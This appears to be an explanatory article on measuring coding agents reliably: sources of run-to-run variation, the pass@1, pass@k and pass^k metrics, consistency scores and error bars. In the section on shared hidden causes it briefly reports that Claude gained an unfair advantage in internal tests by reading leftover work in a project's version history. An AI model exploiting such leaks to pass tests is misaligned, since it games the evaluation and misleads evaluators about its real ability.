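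Running a model in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of running it in 16 bits. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups.

Results from batch-invariant kernels still depend on the type of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out. Anyone who wants to repeat a run exactly therefore has to record the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the software version as well as the seed.

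### From one token to a different result

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and found the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in their own simple harness, nano-agent, the median position of that token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at temperature 0.6 and 32 at zero. Temperature zero delays the first difference by a few dozen tokens in a run of thousands.

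Two chat responses that start to differ in wording might still make the same points. An agent also acts on what it writes, so its tools can magnify the difference. In the two attempts at the Django `Paginator` task, the wording first differed at token 94, and one run then searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The searches returned different text, so from then on the model had different information in each run as well as different wording.

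The outputs split at token 94, before the agent had called any tools, so nothing in its container could have caused the difference. Since the prompt was the same and the temperature was zero, the difference must have arisen where the model was running, most likely from rounding.

It is harder to show that the change of wording caused the failure. An evaluator could restart the agent many times from just after the split, half the time with one wording and half with the other, and compare the success rates. If both halves pass equally often, the wording was harmless and something later in the run caused the failure.

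### What temperature zero does to a score

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero in the hope of steadier scores. Bjarnason and colleagues tested each of their agents both at zero and at the temperature its developers recommend, with ten runs of SWE-bench Verified in each condition. The table gives average scores and standard deviations in percentage points:

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Score there | Score at zero |
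|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The standard deviation rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in none. With ten runs per condition, chance could explain each rise, so the data don't show that temperature zero makes scores more variable. But the six comparisons together make it unlikely that temperature zero reduces the standard deviation by more than about a tenth. This fits the finding on where runs first differ, since two runs that diverge after 50 tokens make almost all of their decisions after that point.

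Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, far more than noise could explain. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems, though they did not test other explanations. Devstral-2's score did not fall, but its recommended temperature of 0.2 is already close to zero.

It is better to test DeepSWE-preview at the temperature its users will run it at. Testing at temperature zero measures an agent that few people would use, and it requires just as many repeat runs.

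### The machine the agent works on

A coding agent installs packages, compiles programs and runs tests, so its results also depend on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how memory and processor limits affect results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in their computing cluster.

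The cause was how the cluster applied the benchmark's recommended limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a ceiling above which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so even a brief spike above that figure could end a run. The official leaderboard used a service that enforced the limits less strictly.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from the strict limits to no limits. Faults fell from 5.8% of runs to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

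Allowing three times the recommended resources cut faults to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With more resources than that, faults fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. The memory limit therefore helps determine which model looks better, and readers can't see this from a single score.

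The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic varied the memory on 227 tasks with ten runs each. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points.

Ten runs on the same cluster would not have revealed any of this, because repeated runs only measure the effect of things that change between them, and the limits did not change. A fixed limit moves every score in the same direction, so the error shows up only when someone repeats the test elsewhere. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their set-ups.

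Some conditions change between runs. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's service slows down when it is busy, so some runs hit their time limits. They did not measure this, but they suggest spreading runs across different times and days.

Results can also vary because the internet changes. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks in May. Nine of them had relied on outside software or data that had changed since the team built the benchmark, even though the containers were fixed. Eight had too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored 12.1% higher on the repaired version, which a reader might have mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

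### When the grader is a stopwatch

Hardware matters even more when the task is to make a program faster, because the grader has to time the program. GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency are three benchmarks of this kind. Each task comes with a reference patch that the project's developers wrote, and the grader compares the agent's speedup with the speedup from that patch.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked whether the reference patches still pass. They timed all 740 patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same memory and number of virtual processors but different Intel and AMD chips, released between 2019 and 2025. No agent took part and the code never changed, so all the variation came from the machines and the timing.

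| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster than the original in all 12 tests | Reference meets the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf comes out worst, even though its timings were the steadiest of the three. The running time of a typical task varied by 1.41 percentage points across the 12 tests, compared with 3.81 for GSO. But most of SWE-Perf's reference patches barely speed up the program, so even a small timing error can make a gain look like a loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that the speedups are small because SWE-Perf times the projects' existing unit tests, which may hardly use the improved code.

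GSO's losses have more to do with its strict rule. The reference patch must normally make each chosen test at least 1.2 times as fast, and a patch close to that threshold can easily miss it once in 12 attempts. Requiring it to pass all 12 is also severe, since more repeats would rule out still more tasks.

*GSO* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also reports that speed-ups differed between three machines, but the agents' overall scores did not, provided that each task had enough computing power. The score compares an agent's patch with the reference patch on the same machine, so a slow machine slows both. This result is compatible with the earlier, less reassuring one, because the comparison cancels out much of the hardware's effect even when the reference patch no longer meets the original rule. An evaluator should therefore time the original program, the reference patch and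 the agent's patch in the same session, and repeat the timings.

### Models behind a service

Most evaluators reach a model through a company's service and can't see what happens inside it. Epoch AI calls the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models, which many companies offer. It ran several open models on 198 science questions through different providers and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model.

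The causes were mostly faults, and few of them would be visible in a score:

- Some providers refused requests when too many arrived at once.
- Some returned empty answers, or cut answers off well before the advertised length.
- Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning effort that Epoch AI had requested through OpenRouter, so a model performed the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if three retries did not produce an answer. It would normally fix such errors before publishing a score, so a careful evaluator should see smaller gaps. The questions required no tools, however, while an agent calls the model many times in a run, and one truncated reply can spoil the whole run.

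Providers served GLM-4.6, one of the newer models in the test, noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Epoch AI says that new releases often come with bugs that disappear over time. Early test results may therefore understate what a model can do, and a later improvement may be due to the provider.

Providers can change how they handle a request even when the request itself stays the same. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of the settings for reasoning effort on recent Claude models. Since then it has passed the setting on. An evaluator who sent identical requests in May and July could have tested a model at two levels of effort and seen results change for a reason other than chance. OpenRouter announced this change in its documentation, but providers don't have to announce every fix or software update.

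The model behind a name can also change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. A company can later redirect a general name like this to another model. A name that includes a date, such as `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, is safer, but the company may shut the model down before anyone can repeat the test. OpenAI scheduled one of its coding models, `gpt-5.1-codex`, to shut down on July 23, 2026.

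Evaluators can watch for changes in the service by running a few fixed tasks every day alongside the main test. If they are comparing two agents, they should alternate runs of each, so that a change is likely to affect both.

### Unsteady graders

A grader that runs ordinary tests usually gives the same verdict each time, as it did when Shen and colleagues graded 46 patches twice. The exceptions tend to involve "flaky" tests, which depend on timing, network access or the order of events. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes repairs to 19 tasks that had flaky parts or instructions that did not match the tests.

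A language model used as the grader adds variation through its own sampling and rounding, and the service that runs it can change. The same is true of a model that plays the user. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this second model can noticeably affect the score, so an evaluator should keep it fixed and record its exact version.

Repeated grading can't detect faulty tasks like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. A test that checks for the wrong behavior rejects a correct patch every time, which distorts the score without adding variation.

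### Separating the sources

An evaluator can separate most of these causes with three tests, starting with the cheapest. Each test lets more things vary than the one before:

| Test | What stays fixed | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Grade one saved output again | The finished code | The grader and its machine |
| Replay one trajectory | The agent's commands | Also the agent's working environment |
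| Run the agent again | The task and the settings | Also the model and its service |

Regrading doesn't require running the agent again, so it takes little compute unless the grader is a language model. Rare faults take many regrades to find. If a test gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, ten regrades will miss the fault about 60% of the time, and an evaluator needs 59 regrades for a 95% chance of seeing it. Regrading several outputs, including some that failed, helps because a flaky test may affect only certain solutions. If the grader measures speed, the regrades should also run on different machines.

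To replay a trajectory, the evaluator starts a new container and runs the recorded commands in order, without the model. The outputs should match the recorded ones apart from harmless details such as times and temporary file names. A failed download, a new package version or a command that runs out of memory indicates that the environment caused the difference. Replay can exaggerate how much such differences affect success, since a live agent might have noticed a failed download and tried again.

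The last test is to run the agent again and find the first difference between the new trajectory and the old one. If that difference is in a tool's output, the environment changed. If it is in the model's text, and everything before it was identical, the cause is the model or the service running it. This works only for the first difference, because after that the two runs are doing different things.

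When scores are numbers and not just passes and failures, the evaluator can also estimate how much each cause contributes. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent causes add up:

variance between runs = variance from the grader + variance from the environment + variance from the model and its service

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points when the evaluator regrades saved outputs, 3 points when replaying trajectories and 5 points when running the agent again. The variances are 4, 9 and 25, so the grader accounts for 4 of the 25, the environment for 5 (9 − 4) and the model and its service for 16 (25 − 9), or 64%. A perfect grader would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 5 to 4.6, so there would be little point in improving the grader first. The regrading and replay figures should be averages over several outputs and trajectories, because the scores for a single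 one may vary unusually little.

With an open model, the evaluator can also divide the model's share of the variation into its sources. On a batch-invariant server with a fixed seed, two runs should produce the same text until a tool returns something different, so any remaining variation comes from the environment. Changing only the seed then shows how much the random draws contribute. This is impossible with a hosted model, but the evaluator can compare runs from the same day with runs from different days. If the daily averages differ by more than the spread within each day would explain, something in the service or the environment has probably changed.

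An evaluator can use the same distinctions to decide what to repeat after changing a benchmark. Terminal-Bench now builds them into its version numbers. The first number goes up when the agent's environment changes, for example through a new memory limit or a reworded task, and everyone then has to rerun their agents. The second goes up when the grader changes, and regrading the saved outputs is enough. The third goes up for changes that leave the old results valid, such as a correction to the documentation.

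## Choosing between pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators commonly summarize repeated runs with one of three numbers. Pass@1 is the average probability that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. Pass@k and pass^k can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, so an evaluator has to know how people will use the agent before choosing between these two metrics.

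### Where the metrics came from

For a single task with success rate *p*, if the runs are independent:

- pass@1 = *p*
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The score for a benchmark is the average of these values over its tasks.

Pass@k is the older of the two multi-run metrics. It became standard through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who credit it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on 164 handwritten problems, each requiring one Python function. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem.

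Extra attempts help most on problems the model solves only occasionally. Three problems in the paper have success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts would solve the second 84% of the time, but even 100 attempts would solve the third only 39% of the time.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for evaluating customer-service agents. A shop that gets the same request from many customers needs the agent to handle it correctly every time. The benchmark has agents deal with simulated customers while following a company's rules, then compares the company's database with the correct final state. GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

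### Estimating them from a set of runs

The true success rate is unknown, so the evaluator runs the agent *n* times on a task and counts the successes, *c*. The standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Chen and colleagues introduced the first formula, and recent work such as *CAST* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, computes pass^k from the same two counts.

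The formulas come from counting groups of runs. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* of the *n* runs, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of these groups contain only failures. Each group is a sample of *k* independent runs, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The share of such groups therefore equals (1 − *p*)ᵏ on average, which makes the pass@k estimate unbiased. The same argument, applied to groups that contain only successes, shows that the pass^k estimate is unbiased.

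Suppose an agent passes six of ten runs and the evaluator wants to know how it would do over three runs. Ten runs form 120 groups of three.

- The four failures form 4 groups, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 0.967.
- The six successes form 20 groups, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.167.

Substituting the observed rate of 0.6 for *p* in the formulas gives 0.936 for pass@3 and 0.216 for pass^3, but this method underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k on average. It is equivalent to drawing three of the ten runs with replacement. The same run can be drawn more than once, so the three results tend to be more alike than those of three new runs. The error can be large when there are few runs. If an agent's true success rate is 0.5 and the evaluator runs it five times, the true pass^5 is 0.03, but this method gives 0.11 on average.

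With many runs, the numbers in the exact formula become enormous. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem, and C(200, 100) has 59 digits. They avoid the problem by multiplying simple fractions instead:

C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) = Π (1 − *k*/*i*), for *i* from *n* − *c* + 1 to *n*

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. If an agent passes six of ten runs on a task, for example, its true pass^3 could easily be 0.09 or 0.42. Averaging over many tasks reduces this error, but a pass^3 estimate for a single task after ten runs should include a wide range.

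### What the average hides

Two agents can have the same pass@1 of 0.5 but succeed in different patterns. For example, agent A might succeed half the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Agent A is better for a team that can run five attempts and reliably pick one that worked. Agent B is better for a team that needs the same jobs to succeed every time, especially if the team can find out which jobs the agent can do.

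The table also shows why an evaluator can't calculate pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power *k*. For agent B this would give 0.03, but the true value is 0.5. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs, which gives it a 42% chance of passing three in a row. That figure is correct for one task, or for tasks that are all equally hard. If 75% is the average over a benchmark, pass^3 could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

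Calculating pass^k or pass@k from the average success rate across tasks can produce large errors. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the average success rate was 0.68. Raising that to the eighth power gives a pass^8 of less than 5%, but the agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight runs, so pass^8 was actually 51%. The same method gives a pass@8 of 99.99%, but the agent solved only 122 tasks, or 81%, at least once.

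Raising the average success rate to the power *k* gives the chance that the agent succeeds on *k* different tasks picked at random. Agents A and B each have a 3% chance of completing five random tasks without a failure. A developer who gives an agent a new bug every day should use this calculation to estimate the chance of a week without failures. Pass^k instead applies to a repeated job, such as a nightly update of the same project.

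### Measured results

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated all three metrics from their ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows two of their agents at the recommended temperatures, and adds the values that an evaluator would get by wrongly using only the average:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 from average alone | pass^5 | pass^5 from average alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
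| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

In five runs, DeepSWE-preview would solve about 15% of the tasks every time, 37% some of the time, and 47% never. Devstral-2 would solve 27% some of the time.

Dividing pass^k by pass@1 gives a ratio that is easier to relate to everyday use. For *k* = 5, it is the probability that an agent that has just solved a task would solve it again in each of the next four runs. This is 45% for DeepSWE-preview and 77% for Devstral-2. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses the same ratio with three runs to measure robustness.

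Bjarnason and colleagues conclude from these results that higher-performing models solve tasks more consistently. The harness seems to matter as well. Of the twelve configurations, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero gained the most from retrying. Its score rose by 24.9 points, from 35.4% with one run to about 60% with five. In nano-agent at the same temperature, the model scored 63.8% with one run. The weaker harness may have made the model unreliable on many tasks it could solve.

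The largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5 is 24.9 points. The paper's introduction describes this as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is wider, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview in the table above.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that evaluators always report all three metrics, which requires almost nothing extra once they have the repeated runs. They call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one, but both depend on *k*, so ten attempts could produce a higher pass@k and a lower pass^k than five.

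### Consistency as a separate score

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that evaluators should measure reliability separately from accuracy. One of their twelve metrics, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

(2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded on the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would therefore score 0 and agent B would score 1.

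If there are enough runs to know the success rates well, outcome consistency is 1 − 2*f*, where *f* is the share of tasks that switch between pass and fail from one run to the next. With few runs, the metric's formula overstates consistency. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and with five runs an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. This bias shrinks the differences between agents but doesn't change their expected order. An earlier preprint contained an error in the formula, so evaluators should use the version in the 2026 conference paper.

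An agent that fails every task every time also scores a perfect 1. This makes sense for a measure of consistency, but the score is useless without accuracy reported alongside it. An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs on every task scores 0.64. If its success rate rises to 50% on every task, its score falls to 0, though most users would prefer the improved version.

This metric is only partly independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with an average success rate *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 for an agent with 10% or 90% accuracy and zero for one with 50%, so the metric is only fair for comparing agents of similar accuracy.

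The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 airline tasks had errors. Besides consistency, the study measured three other aspects of reliability:

- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when a request is reworded, a tool fails or a data format changes.
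- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because a few catastrophic violations could disappear in an average.

Accuracy improved substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs differ more.

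The formula could also explain part of this pattern, because a small model that fails many tasks every time gets full marks for consistency on them, while a better model that occasionally solves some of those tasks loses marks. Settings may also have contributed, because the team set the temperature to zero where they could but had to leave reasoning models at their defaults. On coding tasks, though, Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature zero did little to reduce variation between runs.

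Neither benchmark asks agents to repair software, and the study used only one harness for each. Its results are a reason to measure the consistency of coding agents, but they don't show how consistent coding agents are.

### Is consistency worth measuring?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent's reliability should be measured separately from its accuracy, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep building harder benchmarks. They accept that a separate measure would be redundant for an agent with perfect accuracy, since it would succeed every time. Two agents with the same accuracy can also fail in different ways. If one always fails on the same tasks, its users can learn to avoid those tasks, but they can't do this if the failures change from run to run.

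The reply is convincing for agents with middling scores, but less so on benchmarks that agents have almost solved. An agent with 97% accuracy has an outcome consistency of at least 0.88, so the measure can add little. An evaluator would learn more by testing the agent on harder tasks.

Consistency can also be undesirable. An agent for brainstorming should not produce the same ideas each time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may cope badly with unexpected obstacles. Training for consistency could discourage a model from exploring new strategies. Rabanser and colleagues respond that users can reweight or drop metrics to suit their needs. They regard consistency as essential for an agent that generates code in an automated pipeline.

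Variation can count for or against a coding agent, depending on how it is used. The overall reliability score would penalize agent A for the variation that makes it the better choice for a developer who can pay for five attempts.

### Common mistakes

#### Counting tests as runs

The pass@k estimator takes the number of runs, but a programmer could easily give it the number of tests instead. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one submission passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Both submissions fail because neither passes all its tests, but treating the tests as runs gives them pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.000.

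In simulated data, the mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 when the correct values were between 0 and 0.12. Jiang and colleagues present it as a problem with current benchmarks, but the faulty code they examine is from their own benchmark, so it is unclear how common the mistake is elsewhere. They call the corrected metric "reliability@k", which is misleading because it is ordinary pass@k, and an agent can score well on it while failing most of its runs.

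They also ran Claude Code once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On average, its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests, but only one of the five solved its task. One patch passed 644 of 646 tests and failed the two that checked for the requested change. Most hidden tests only check that existing features still work, so an agent can pass nearly all of them without fixing anything.

#### Too few runs

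An evaluator needs at least *k* runs of each task to estimate pass@k or pass^k without bias, and should have more. With exactly five runs, the estimate of pass@5 for a task can only be 0 or 1. Earlier work had used exactly *k* samples per task, and Chen and colleagues introduced their estimator because this can give very noisy results. They used twice as many samples as their largest *k*.

#### Leaving out *k* or *n*

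DeepSWE-preview solves 52.9% of SWE-bench Verified in at least one of five attempts, but its pass@1 is 34.4%. If a developer reported the 52.9% without mentioning the five attempts, most readers would take it for pass@1. The number of runs behind a pass@1 estimate also matters. *PythonSaga* (2024), a Python benchmark, notes that StarCoder's developers used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models they reached through a service. Both sample sizes produce a valid pass@1, but the estimate from 20 samples is much less certain.

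#### Runs that share a hidden cause

The formulas assume that the runs of a task are independent. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail together. Leftover files and cached data can also make runs succeed together. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project's version history, which still contained work from earlier runs.

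Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs on three days out of four, and in none on the fourth because the model's service is down. Its average success rate is 60%. If someone runs it three times on the same day, the chance that all three runs succeed is 38%, compared with 22% if the runs were independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 74%, compared with 94%. Retrying on the same day helps less than it would with independent runs, because every retry fails when the service is down.

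*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that any condition shared between runs that changes the success rate raises pass^k and lowers pass@k, relative to independent runs with the same average. The paper proposes treating the gap between the measured pass^k and the average success rate to the power *k* as a warning sign of such a condition. This doesn't work for a whole benchmark score, because differences in difficulty between tasks create the same kind of gap. DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 is 15.5%, far above its average success rate to the fifth power, 0.5%, and this gap would appear even if all its runs were independent. To find a shared cause, an evaluator should look at one task at a time and compare groups of runs from different days or machines.

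### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend replacing pass@k with an estimate of the success rate and a range of plausible values around it. Their method is Bayesian: it starts with a prior, a description of what the evaluator believes before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *c* successes in *n* runs of a task, the updated estimate is

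estimated success rate = (*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

variance = (*c* + 1)(*n* − *c* + 1) / ((*n* + 2)²(*n* + 3))

For six successes in ten runs, the Bayesian estimate is 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The benefit is clearer when all ten runs succeed, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail, while the Bayesian estimate is 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A benchmark's score is the average of the task estimates, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their variances, divided by the number of tasks. The method also works with partial credit.

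With this prior, the Bayesian score ranks agents in the same order as the ordinary average, provided every agent has the same number of runs. Its advantage is a better measure of uncertainty. The score can be confusing when there are few runs, because the prior pulls every estimate towards one half. An agent that solves 97% of tasks, with one run per task, would get a Bayesian score of only 66%. The ordinary average is the better number to publish, and Hariri and colleagues show how to rescale the uncertainty to fit it.

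To compare the methods, they ran models 80 times on each question from four mathematics competitions and measured how many runs each method needed to produce a stable ranking. With 11 models, the Bayesian ranking needed about 44 runs on one competition and 27 on another, while ranking by pass@k needed at least 69 and 48 on the same two. On a third competition, no method reliably produced a stable ranking within 80 runs.

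This comparison is designed in a way that favors the Bayesian method, because it ranks agents by average success over all 80 runs and treats that ranking as correct. Pass@k doesn't measure average success. Agents A and B have the same average, but their pass@5 scores would differ no matter how many runs were made. The experiment shows that pass@k is a poor way to estimate average performance, but pass@k may still be the right measure for a team that plans to make several attempts.

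An evaluator can also apply the Bayesian approach to pass^k. For six successes in ten runs, it gives a pass^3 estimate of 0.23, compared with 0.17 from the unbiased formula and 0.22 from the shortcut. The estimates differ this much because ten runs give little information about a single task.

### Matching the metric to the decision

People review the output of most coding assistants before using it, so an occasional failure wastes some of their time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works without supervision. An agent needs a success rate of about 99% on a job to have a 90% chance of completing it ten times in a row.

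The metric should also influence the choice of sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that one small model did best at a temperature of 0.2 on pass@1 and 0.8 on pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so at least one of them is more likely to be correct. An agent tuned to do well in a single run may therefore gain less from repeated attempts.

Pass@k can also help check the benchmark itself. Anthropic advises that a task is probably broken if a leading model never solves it in 100 runs.

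| Decision | What to report | How to choose *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Use an agent whose work a person will review | pass@1 | Not needed |
| Let an agent repeat the same job unattended | pass^k for that job | The number of times it must succeed in a row |
| Give an agent a series of different tasks | pass@1 to the power *k* | The number of tasks that must all succeed |
| Pay for several attempts and keep one | pass@k, as the most a selector could achieve | The number of attempts the budget allows |
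| Choose between agents for general use | pass@1 over several runs, with its uncertainty | Not needed |
| Find out which tasks an agent handles reliably | The success rate of each task | Not needed |
| Look for broken tasks | pass@k for each task | A large number, such as 100 |
| Judge the risk of a harmful action | The chance that at least one of *k* runs causes harm | The number of runs expected in use |

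## Telling whether one agent is better than another

Stephanie Jarmak, who wrote *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. One scored 0.054 higher on average, but its whole lead came from a single task, on which it scored 0.300 higher. When Jarmak ran both configurations three more times, the average lead shrank to 0.0035, and both scored 0.800 on that task in each of the new runs.

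For someone choosing between two agents, run-to-run variation is noise. They want to know whether the agent that scored higher would do so again if both were rerun, and usually also whether it would do so on other tasks of the same kind. Repeating the runs can show that the lead is stable on the tasks already tested, but showing that it holds on other tasks requires testing more tasks.

### Two sources of noise in a score

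A benchmark score would change somewhat if the agent attempted the same tasks again. This is run noise. The score would also change if the benchmark's makers had happened to pick other, similar tasks, which is task-sampling noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how to separate the two for language models. With *N* tasks and *K* runs of each,

variance of the score = (*D* + *R*/*K*) / *N*

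*D* is the variance of the per-task success rates. It is large when the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. *R* is the average over the tasks of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. Running each task more times shrinks the *R* term but does not change *D*. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool and that results on different tasks are independent.

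Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved an average of 63.5% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs.

- In one run, every result is 0 or 1, so *D* + *R* = 0.635 × 0.365 = 0.232. The standard error of a one-run score is √(0.232/500), or 2.15 points.
- The variance between runs is *R*/500 = 0.011², so *R* is about 0.061.
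- That leaves about 0.171 for *D*.

With ten runs, the standard error is √((0.171 + 0.006)/500), or 1.88 points. With unlimited runs, it would still be 1.85. A 95% interval after ten runs therefore extends 3.7 points either side of the score. If the interval were calculated only from the spread of the ten scores, it would extend 0.7 points either side.

Run noise makes up 26% of the one-run variance here, because the agent solves most tasks either nearly always or nearly never. In a theoretical example by Miller, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and run noise makes up two-thirds of the variance. Evaluators gain more from repeated runs when their agent's success rates are closer to Miller's example.

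Researchers disagree about when it is acceptable to ignore task-sampling noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) argues that it almost never is, because people use benchmarks to judge an underlying ability. Wang criticizes the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its error bars on run noise alone, but allows exceptions when the questions themselves are the goal, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) treat performance on the benchmark and performance on a wider population of tasks as two different things to measure, each with its own error bar.

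A company can leave out *D* if it tests an agent on the exact jobs the agent will run every night. Someone using a SWE-bench score to predict how an agent will handle their own bugs needs *D*, and even the wider interval understates their uncertainty, because the benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of those bugs. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

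Evaluators can estimate both quantities from the grid of results, which has a row for each task and a column for each run. *R* is the average of the within-row variances, each computed with a divisor of *K* − 1. *D* is the variance of the row averages minus *R*/*K*. Without this subtraction, run noise inflates the estimate of *D*. When Wang compared two models with five answers per question, omitting the correction caused an error of about 70% in the task-sampling variance, even with 2,000 questions.

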